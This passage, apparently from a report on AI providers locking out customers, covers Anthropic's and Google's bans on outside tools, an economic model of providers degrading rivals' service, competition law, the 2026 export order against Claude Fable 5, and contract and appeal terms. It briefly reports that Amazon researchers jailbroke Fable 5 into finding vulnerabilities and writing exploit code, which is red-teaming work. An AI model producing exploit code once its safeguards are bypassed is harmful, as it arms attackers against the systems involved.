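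In May Anthropic announced credits of $20 to $200 a month for outside tools, charged at API prices. This would have let OpenClaw users back in, but Zed, which makes one of the affected code editors, called the plan a major cost increase for heavy users of agents. Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), outside apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits after the pause. But Anthropic's current Claude Code rules forbid developers to route requests through their users' subscriptions, and the company reserves the right to enforce this "without prior notice". A product that a small firm builds this way could therefore suddenly stop working, even if its customers' accounts stay open.

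### Google subscribers who lost their accounts

In February 2026, Google disabled some customers' access to its coding tool, Antigravity. In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the first customer to post reports finding a message about a terms of service violation, with no email before or after it. Others say that Google kept charging them, or that two support departments each sent them to the other. The first customer also mentions a company that lost half of its Pro accounts in one day. One user remembers a warning, though a poor one, and another thinks it was obvious that subscriptions were for official tools and that everything else required an API key.

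Mohan, the former Windsurf chief executive who now worked on Antigravity, gave Google's explanation. He defended cutting users off without notice, though eight months earlier he had objected to getting less than five days. He wrote that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service and that Google had needed to quickly cut off users who were "not using the product as intended", according to VentureBeat. He acknowledged that some of them hadn't known the rule. On 27 February Google readmitted everyone it had restricted for using outside tools and named the forbidden tools in its published guidance, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). If Google was willing to readmit all of them, a warning would probably have been enough for most.

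Sources differ on how much access the affected customers lost. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), the restrictions extended to "broader Google accounts" in some cases. But a customer in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* could still use the Gemini web app, which suggests a narrower block in that case.

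*WORD OF CAUTION* gives the clearest account of a wider freeze. A small organisation lost its whole Google cloud account on 31 March after an employee tested OpenClaw for about two hours. The freeze covered the database behind the marketing department's dashboard and the backups, because the organisation had made them with Google's own tools. The organisation paid for technical support, but the staff could only tell it to wait for the appeal. The employee admits breaking Google's terms, but the test used the Gemini API, which Google recommends for outside tools, so a subscriber exploiting a flat price can't be the explanation. Google's side of the case is not public.

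Google had promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future, but some users still couldn't find or use them. In *Request for Account Review* (2026), a customer blocked in mid-April for testing OpenCode says they received neither an email nor a reinstatement form. Another customer, who could still use the Gemini web app, had found the form and submitted it several times without an answer.

### When it pays to serve a rival badly

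*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) gives a mathematical model of the temptation a provider faces when it competes with its customers. One provider has its own app and also sells access to an AI model to several independent companies with rival apps. The provider decides how good a service each app gets, and can hold rivals back with slower replies, tighter limits or missing features. The rivals decide whether to buy, and consumers then choose an app.

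Giving rivals worse service brings some of their consumers to the provider's own app. But it also drives away some rivals, and the provider loses the fees they paid. With simpler letters than Besanson uses, the most profitable gap between the two levels of service is:

Q − q = (1 ÷ c) × { a × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × r × e ÷ q }

- Q and q are the quality of service, from 0 to 1, that the provider gives its own app and each rival.
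- S and s are the market shares of the provider's app and of each rival.
- m is the provider's profit margin on its app, and a is the share of an app's quality that depends on the AI model.
- p is the price of access, and r is the probability that a rival buys it.
- e is the percentage by which that probability falls when service gets 1% worse.
- c measures how steeply the provider's costs rise as it improves the service.

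The part before the minus sign is the gain from winning consumers, and the part after it is the access revenue at risk. Discrimination is profitable if the gain is larger.

If the provider's app has 40% of the market and each rival has 10%, the provider's margin in Besanson's model is about 1.67. With a = 0.75 and his baseline values for the other parameters (p = 0.15, r = 0.5, e = 0.5 and c = 1), the provider does best by giving its own app a quality of 0.30 and its rivals 0.17. The gain from consumers is 0.35 and the revenue at risk is 0.22, a difference of 0.13. This simplified calculation holds market shares fixed, although they would shift as quality changed.

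Suppose rivals can easily switch to another provider, so e rises to 1.4. The revenue at risk grows to 0.35, which cancels the gain, and the provider does best by treating everyone equally. Even a satisfied customer therefore has a reason to keep a second provider ready. Besanson counts every way of leaving in e, including closing down, moving to another provider and sending only part of the work elsewhere.

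He also describes a provider that treats everyone equally at first, then lowers the quality of its service once customers have built their products around it. The harder it is to switch, the worse the service can get before a customer leaves, as with the letting agency.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only one provider, although Besanson counts three large ones in the enterprise market. He defends the assumption by arguing that a customer can be tied to one supplier even in a market with several, but accepts that software for routing requests between models weakens such ties. Developers' reactions to Anthropic's restrictions suggest that many were not closely tied to Anthropic. OpenCode quickly arranged for OpenAI's subscribers to use their plans in its tool. When Anthropic announced its May credits, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to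 Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

The formula also describes bad service better than it describes a complete refusal. If e stays fixed, the revenue at risk grows without limit as q approaches zero, so the provider always supplies its rivals with something. Besanson analyzes separately what happens when a provider withholds a better model, and finds that the provider gains more as that model's lead grows and as more customers are excluded. Windsurf was in a similar position in May 2025, when it had the older Claude models while Cursor had Claude 4. Besanson accepts that a provider may also withhold a model for safety reasons.

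His scores for real companies are less trustworthy than the reasoning behind them. He puts the gap at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, and says readers can reconstruct such figures from the values he lists. But with those values, his formula gives Google's own app a quality of at most 0.08, so the gap can't be 0.27 even if rivals score zero. He gives no number for Anthropic's coding business and only recommends monitoring it. By April 2026, he had found no public evidence that Claude Code got better service than rival tools on the same API.

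### Shortage, subsidy, security or foreclosure?

Kaplan's explanation for why Windsurf lost access, that Anthropic didn't want to supply OpenAI, fits the facts best. Computing power was also scarce at Anthropic. Axios reports that the company had struggled to maintain enough of it, partly because programmers who ran agents preferred Claude, and a provider that can't serve everyone may sensibly favour customers who will still be there next year. But scarcity doesn't explain why Windsurf lost access while Cursor kept it, or why Anthropic restored Windsurf's access within two days of the Cognition deal. Windsurf's users could also keep using Claude with their own API keys, and each of those requests needed as much computing as before.

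The cost argument is much stronger for OpenClaw. Anthropic kept supplying Claude to OpenClaw's users but ended their flat price. According to VentureBeat (2026), outside tools often cost more to serve than Claude Code because they were worse at caching, which means reusing text the model has already processed. Yet heavy users of Claude Code could also consume far more than they paid for, and they kept their flat price. Anthropic was therefore both limiting a subsidy and reserving it for its own product. This gave customers a financial reason to give up rival tools, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

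Security is a reasonable ground for blocking software that falsely identifies itself as Claude Code, since a provider needs to know which program is using an account. It is a weaker ground for keeping customers locked out after they have disconnected that software.

Outsiders could test some of these explanations. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own app and its API at the same time of day for months. A temporary shortage should slow both or eventually end, so a lasting gap would need another explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because the app may add searches or hidden instructions that the API lacks. For a refusal like Windsurf's, an investigator would need records of how much capacity was free that week and whether customers of similar size that didn't compete with Anthropic lost any. If caching is the real objection to outside tools, Anthropic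 could offer the flat price to any tool that reuses text as efficiently as Claude Code.

### What competition law says about refusing to supply

American law gives suppliers wide freedom to choose their customers. Refusing a customer can violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, only if the supplier has monopoly power or a realistic prospect of gaining it. Courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. In the estimate Besanson uses, Anthropic had 32% of enterprise API use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. A court might define a narrower market, such as models for coding, but the plaintiff would first have to prove that this definition is correct.

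US antitrust law rarely requires even a monopolist to supply a competitor. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales, apparently to weaken the rival. In *Trinko* (2004) the Court said that case was near the outer limit of antitrust liability. Like the ski company, Anthropic stopped selling to an existing customer that was offering to pay. But if Anthropic had no spare computing capacity, it could sell that customer's share to someone else and lose nothing, so proof of a shortage could defeat the claim. A 2021 ruling is also discouraging for software companies. A federal judge held that Facebook's general policy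 of refusing API access to competing apps did not violate antitrust law.

European law is stricter with dominant companies, although authorities seldom find dominance below a 40% market share. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a chemical maker stopped supplying an existing customer because it wanted to make the finished drug itself, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was an abuse. *Bronner* (1998) required companies seeking access to a rival's delivery network to show that it was indispensable to them. The court relaxed that requirement in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let a charging app work with Android Auto, its system for cars. It ruled that an app maker need not show that a platform is indispensable if the dominant owner developed it with outside companies' use in mind. AI providers sell access to their APIs to outside developers, so a dominant one might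 fall under the same rule, but it could still defend a refusal on security or technical grounds.

EU and US law also treat Anthropic's price gap differently. A margin squeeze occurs when a supplier charges rivals so much for an input that they can't match the price of its own product. EU law can treat a margin squeeze by a dominant company as an abuse in itself. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *linkLine* (2009) that a supplier with no duty to deal with its rivals has no duty to leave them a profitable margin. A small company that buys Claude at API prices and competes with a subsidised Claude Code would have a better argument in the EU, if it could first show that Anthropic was dominant.

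Germany's competition act protects businesses that depend on a particular supplier and have no adequate and reasonable alternative, even if the supplier isn't dominant. The supplier may not obstruct them unfairly or treat them worse than others without an objective reason. A small software company could try to prove its dependence by showing how much it would cost to rebuild its product for another model. But Besanson estimates that antitrust enforcement after the event takes five to ten years, which is one reason he would rather give large providers an explicit duty to serve customers on equal terms.

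## The government order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest Claude models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from everyone, including customers in the United States. It had little choice in this case, unlike when it cut off Windsurf.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to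 exploit one of them.

Customers knew nothing about what happened next, and accounts of it differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who claimed that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before about a national security threat.

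At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to have a licence to provide either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours.

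On 26 June Commerce let a list of more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Businesses that used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud were promised access as quickly as possible but given no date.

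### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Under US export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A provider can see a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. A Canadian on a temporary visa in Ohio, paying with an American card, looks like an American customer to the provider. Anthropic said it shut down the models because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

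Business accounts make the problem worse. If one worker in 20 were a foreign person under the rule, a firm with nine staff, such as the letting agency, would have about a 37% chance of employing at least one, and a firm with 110 users would almost certainly employ one. Anthropic often can't see the individual users behind an API customer. Guessing would have been reckless, because a wilful breach of export controls can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

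Anthropic might have readmitted American companies sooner by asking them to certify who would use the models, but that would have passed the compliance work to its customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, suggests how much work that could be. It recommends finding every internal tool, automated workflow and outside product that could send a request to a restricted model, then checking whether foreign employees or contractors could use any of them. In a nine-person agency, which unlike a large company has no compliance department, the owner would have to do this.

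### What businesses lost

Most small firms probably lost little, because they had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Someone using the chat assistant could switch to another model and keep working with the same files and conversations, whereas Belo's staff had lost access to the models, files and conversations in April.

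The risk was greater for software that called Fable 5 by name or switched automatically to the newest model. Without a fallback, such software stops working when the model goes offline. Greenberg Traurig also warns that a business may need to check its customer contracts, data rules and testing procedures before it sends the same work to another model.

The most detailed claim of harm comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government on 23 June, saying it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing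 to competitors.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) says Legion's team lost its ability to do its job, which seems exaggerated. Legion had managed without Fable 5 until 9 June and could still use Opus 4.8, and any rivals that used Claude had lost Fable 5 too. But Legion would have had a much better argument if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, because rivals with only American staff would have kept the model.

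Subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026). This is less certain because Anthropic didn't mention refunds when it announced the withdrawal or the return. If it is right, customers had to choose between the refund and the model 11 days before the model came back. After the return, paid plans included some use of Fable 5 at no extra cost until 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Whether or not Anthropic meant this as compensation, it gave subscribers about as many days as they had lost.

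Fable 5 was also slightly less useful to programmers when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon had found, but it flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 then passed those requests to Opus 4.8.

### Whom could a customer challenge?

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day of the order. It told customers what had happened, which models were affected and what it believed the government's concern was, and it apologised. That was a much better explanation than Belo received. But Anthropic was partly guessing, because Lutnick had given it no specific details of the security concern.

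According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 but sued only the government. A claim against Anthropic would have been weak, since providers' contracts commonly allow them to suspend a service to comply with the law. Even if Legion had won, Anthropic couldn't have restored access.

Suing the government is difficult too. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute that businesses normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a customer must argue that Commerce went beyond the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and asked the court to block the order during the case and then set it aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, before any reported ruling, which left the court little to decide.

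Even a court victory might not have covered Legion's losses. In *Omnia* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a customer who lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government took over the steel company's entire output during the First World War. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. An AI customer whose supplier has to stop serving it is in a similar position.

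On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June, and Commerce partly relented that day.

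Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks between Anthropic and the government. The only review that mattered took place in those talks, and customers had no part in it. Anthropic promptly explained the loss of access, but for customers it was still an unaccountable lockout because they had no effective way to get the decision reviewed.

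### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, and Commerce does not have to publish it or consult anyone. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but it had not used one against an AI model before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, since it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including in the United States.

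The regulation Lutnick cited is much narrower. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence use he feared or why a rule about those countries should stop a Canadian from drafting legal software.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, probably receives the technology itself, while a customer only sends a question and gets an answer. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained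 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

Commerce could reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this method with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. The comparison weakens Commerce's argument, though Commerce could say copying a model this way is easier or more dangerous than reconstructing source code.

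Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He points out that the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's answers if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. If Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers, Commerce might justify a complete ban as a precaution. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. And Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers.

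### Was the danger serious enough?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, the government had good reasons to act before consulting anyone and to keep quiet about the technique.

Anthropic's tests suggest otherwise, since every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also says government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though it had an interest in reporting this. Commerce hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts.

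The remedy is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and barring foreigners would have left much of the danger in place. The government probably chose a rule about nationality because export control was the power it could use most quickly.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary testing and explicitly barred mandatory licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the export order "the mandatory preclearance regime" that the executive order "disclaimed". The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with R Street about regulation, also concludes that the framework is now "voluntary" in name only.

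Providers have reason to act as if they need government permission to launch a model, although no published rule requires it and one 19-day order does not amount to a licensing system. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent and fair. A future law could also help small businesses if it required notice to customers or gave them time to switch. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no tool except more private letters. Small firms can't plan for these letters because they aren't allowed to see them, but they can treat a model released last week as less dependable than one that has been on sale for a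 year.

### Owners, documents and passports

Anthropic also has its own restrictions, and doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia, and some other countries. In September 2025 it extended these restrictions to any firm, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic argued that governments there could force such firms to hand over data or help military and intelligence services, and that companies had used subsidiaries abroad to get around its rules.

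A design studio in Singapore could therefore lose Claude because a Chinese company bought 51% of it, even if its staff, customers and work stayed the same. Unlike the June order, this rule is public, so an owner can consider it before selling shares. But a small firm may not know who ultimately owns its investors, and a provider relying on company records can also misidentify the owners.

Anthropic asks some users to prove their identity with a government document, which helps it exclude people who hide their location or return after a ban. A passport also shows citizenship, which Anthropic could not determine on 12 June. In October 2026, holders of Russian passports living in other countries complained of losing access to Claude. The complaints rest on the users' own statements. Anthropic has confirmed its rules on location and company ownership, but a ban on Russian citizens as such is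 unconfirmed. A login during a family visit to Russia, or an old Russian phone number, could also have triggered the location rule.

These causes are easy to confuse. The customer in *None-US Claude users* lost the account on 17 June, five days after the export order, and suspected a connection with Fable. The suspension email cited the rules on supported countries, and the timing is the only evidence of a connection in the customer's post. Anthropic refunded the monthly fee and the unused credits.

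### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, had a similar problem with Microsoft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its measures against Russia. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's staff from services including Outlook email and Teams.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It said that Microsoft had suspended its services without notice, that Nayara had paid for its licences in full, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, after about eight days, and the case ended without a ruling on who was right.

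Microsoft had reason to be cautious because it does a lot of business in the EU and could be penalized there for breaking sanctions. But the quick reversal suggests that it had more freedom than Anthropic had in June 2026, which is probably why suing Microsoft helped. An Indian court could put pressure on Microsoft, which has offices and many customers in India, but no court order against Anthropic could have lifted the US export controls.

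The lawsuit may not have been the only cause. Nayara runs one of India's largest refineries and thousands of filling stations, so a prolonged suspension would have alarmed other Indian companies and perhaps the government. A small Indian software firm could bring the same claim but would not have that influence.

Ownership mattered differently in Nayara's case and under Anthropic's 2025 rule. Rosneft's stake alone is just short of the majority needed to trigger Anthropic's rule, but staying below that threshold didn't protect Nayara because the EU had named the company directly. A foreign firm that depends on an American provider may therefore have to consider the laws of its own country, the United States, and any other place where the provider does business.

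### The added risk for foreign firms

In June, both foreign and American customers lost Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. This may have helped the foreign customers, because American businesses also had a reason to complain and the government had to explain why it had taken a product away from its own citizens. A provider that holds its users' identity documents can apply a future order to foreigners alone.

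| Customer | If the provider withdraws the model from everyone | If the provider can sort users by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| American firm with no foreign staff | Loses the model | Keeps it |
| American firm with foreign staff, such as Legion | Loses the model | Keeps it, but must keep some staff from using it |
| Foreign firm | Loses the model | Loses it while American rivals keep it |

The partial release on 26 June resembled the last column, except that the American organisations on the list regained Mythos 5 for their foreign staff as well. Partners abroad had to wait. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, had lost access, according to The Next Web. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the original order also cut off foreign organisations working on cyber defence.

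A foreign firm is also in a weaker position to object. Legion argued partly that the models are informational materials, which a federal statute protects from some trade restrictions. An American customer could add a constitutional free speech claim, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreign firms also have no member of Congress to write a letter on their behalf. Their own government may help, but it has to negotiate with Washington, as Anthropic did.

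"Global customers will have a harder time committing to purchasing US-made AI", one industry source predicted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). American technology companies have a reason to stress this danger because they want fewer export controls. The quick return of Fable 5 may also have reassured some buyers. Foreign firms kept access to Opus 4.8 for all 19 days, so a business that had tested its product on that model before June could have carried on, though with no guarantee that the next order would leave older models available.

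## What the providers' contracts and appeal procedures promise

Providers usually cut off customers under the terms of their contracts, although the Commerce Department left Anthropic little choice in June 2026. A small firm accepts the provider's contract online and can't change it. That contract determines much of what happens after a lockout, including whether the firm gets any money back.

### Four standard contracts

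The table below compares the business terms of the three providers with those of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online contracts. OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. The table quotes OpenAI's more detailed wording from the May 2025 version, for which ConductAtlas lists the same grounds for suspension, cap on damages and deletion rule. The Google column combines changes up to September 2026 with older clauses of its cloud terms. AWS (2026) last updated its agreement on 1 June.

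| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Anthropic "reasonably believes" there is an attack, a rule violation, a legal bar or a "material increase in the cost" of service | A legal requirement, a violation of the agreement or a "Security Emergency" | A violation left uncorrected for 24 hours, a security or legal risk, or a risk of non-payment | AWS "reasonably" determines there is a security risk, possible fraud or liability, a material breach, non-payment or insolvency |
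| Notice | "Reasonable efforts", no deadline | "Reasonable efforts" to notify first, unless urgent | 24 hours to correct many violations, none in urgent cases | At the moment of suspension |
| Duty to give reasons for a suspension | None | None | On request, unless the law forbids it | None |
| Refund of prepaid credit | Separate credit terms apply | None, unless the law requires it | None for Gemini credit, except on a switch to paying afterwards | No refund clause |
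| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, but nothing for a suspension | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, but nothing for unavailability |
| Uptime promise | None | None | Separate agreements for some services | Separate agreements for some services, with no credits for a suspension |
| Data after termination | No promise of an export | Deletion within 30 days | Customer must copy it beforehand | 30 days to retrieve it, but not after termination for cause |
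| Forum for disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers | Arbitration, or small claims court | Californian courts for US customers | Depends on the customer's country |

Whether a mistaken suspension breaches the contract depends on the contract's wording. Anthropic and AWS need only a reasonable belief that something is wrong to suspend a customer, so an honest and reasonable mistake isn't a breach. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows suspension when the "Customer violates" its rules. Read literally, this means OpenAI breaches the agreement if it suspends a customer who broke no rules, unless it can rely on another ground for suspension.

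Anthropic can also suspend customers for reasons other than misuse. It can suspend a customer if serving them would become much more expensive. Its terms also forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service" without approval, and it can suspend those who do. A small company whose coding tool competes with Claude Code may therefore be in breach from its first day, even if Anthropic sells to it for years.

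### Suspending a customer is easier than terminating one

Before Anthropic terminates a contract for breach, it must give 30 days' notice "detailing the nature of the breach", and the customer can use that time to fix it. Anthropic does not have to give notice or a specific reason when it suspends a customer, although a suspension leaves the customer equally unable to work and has no time limit. If there is no breach, Anthropic can still terminate with 30 days' notice and does not have to give a reason.

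An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* committed the company to reasonable efforts to give customers "the opportunity to resolve the issue" before suspending them. The May 2025 agreement dropped that promise but added two provisions. OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend a single offending user before acting itself, and it must try to limit any suspension to what the emergency requires. Anthropic's commercial terms contain neither provision, although both would have suited Belo's case.

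Google's terms now let it act faster against customers. According to ConductAtlas, it may suspend a customer who hasn't corrected a violation within 24 hours. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026) reports that since September Google can also terminate immediately if it decides that a breach can't be fixed, and can suspend customers who pay by bank transfer even if no bill is late. The new terms define "Customer Malfeasance" to include attempts to avoid fees, which might worry customers who are trying to limit their spending. For such attempts, Google can charge a full month for every user account active that month.

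Google also sells Gemini under a second contract, which combines the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) with Google's general API terms. The 2021 text of the general terms lets Google end access at any time and for any reason, and limits damages to six months' payments. A firm that uses Gemini under these terms instead of through Google Cloud may get a weaker contract for the same model.

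Businesses that buy outside models through AWS may have to accept the seller's own licence as well as AWS's contract, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS may also terminate immediately if its relationship with a technology partner ends, so a dispute between AWS and a model's maker could end a customer's access.

Employees who use individual plans have different contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover its individual plans. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company suspend a user if it "determines" that they broke a rule, a lower bar than in its business agreement. But the terms also expressly allow an appeal, which the May 2025 business agreement does not.

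### How to appeal

A banned Claude user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate. The same team handles review requests for organisations on hold. Anthropic bases an API customer's warnings on violations across the whole account, and a customer who thinks a warning is mistaken has to email the company.

OpenAI's route depends on what the customer has received:

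1. Use the appeal link in the notification email.
2. If the email is out of reach, fill in the general appeal form.
3. If no email came, contact support through the chat in OpenAI's help centre.
4. Give the user ID and organisation ID, explain how the account was used, and list any steps taken to fix the problem. If a thief may have used it, add the dates and details of any unauthorised charges.

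OpenAI promises that its team will review an appeal "as promptly as possible" but gives no deadline. For ChatGPT Business, its team plan, it also promises to restore access if it finds no violation. The appeal form asks for a lot of information from someone who may not know what they are accused of.

Google sends the owner of a suspended cloud project to an appeals page in its console. AWS tells a customer about a suspension when it happens, but its suspension clause includes no appeal procedure.

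Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in these instructions that someone uninvolved in the ban will review the appeal. Anthropic told Belo that its own staff had already confirmed the violation, so an appeal could go back to the same person, who could easily make the same mistake from the same fragments of conversation.

### An export of 235 bytes

The customer in *None-US Claude users* tried Anthropic's data export for banned users in June 2026. The customer had used Claude for more than two years but received a file of about 235 bytes, enough for roughly two sentences. It contained a name, phone number, time zone and similar account details, but no conversations. Several more attempts gave much the same result.

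This is one user's account, and the cause may have been a technical fault. Anthropic can restrict exports after some violations, but that doesn't obviously explain the missing conversations, since the suspension email cited the rules on supported countries, not the customer's requests to Claude. *None-US Claude users* also mentions a wait of about ten business days for the review. The customer kept at least the most important chats, having copied them by hand beforehand.

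The contracts promise business customers even less. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination but may keep anything it considers abusive, and its agreement doesn't require it to hand over a copy first. AWS gives departing customers 30 days to collect their data once they have paid what they owe, but customers terminated for cause don't get this period. Customers wrongly accused of fraud have the weakest right to their records, which they may need more than other customers do.

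Businesses may not get their money back either. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), credit expires after a year, and OpenAI can cancel the balance when it suspends an account. Providers can be more generous than their contracts require, as when Anthropic refunded the customer with the 235-byte file.

### What a firm could recover for a $20,000 loss

Suppose a translation company pays $500 a month for 20 seats. A mistaken suspension locks it out for a week, and it loses $20,000: $13,000 in profit from a cancelled contract, $4,000 for freelancers to finish urgent work, and $3,000 in compensation to a client for a late delivery.

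If Anthropic reasonably believed that the company broke a rule, the company gets nothing, because Anthropic accepts "no liability" for the consequences of a suspension. If the belief was unreasonable, the company can argue that this clause doesn't apply. But the general limits on damages still exclude lost profits and the cost of substitute services, which removes $17,000 from the claim. An arbitrator would probably also exclude the late-delivery payment as an indirect loss, leaving the price of a week's service, about $115.

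| Situation | Likely recovery | Most the firm could hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reasonable mistake | $0 | $0 |
| Anthropic, unreasonable mistake | $115 | $3,115 |
| OpenAI, breach by ordinary mistake | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| OpenAI, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Depends on proof | $20,000 |
| AWS, any loss from unavailability | $0 | $0 |

OpenAI's contract is better for the customer because it excludes lost profits but doesn't mention substitute services, which courts often treat as a direct loss. The freelancers and the late-delivery payment add up to $7,000, but the contract caps liability at 12 months' payments, which is $6,000. For a company that had been a customer for only three months, the cap would be $1,500. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, an exception that OpenAI kept in its 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to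 aggregate liability cap* (2026). But a detector's occasional mistake is unlikely to count as gross negligence.

These are estimates of how an arbitrator might read the clauses, and local law could change the results.

### What US law adds

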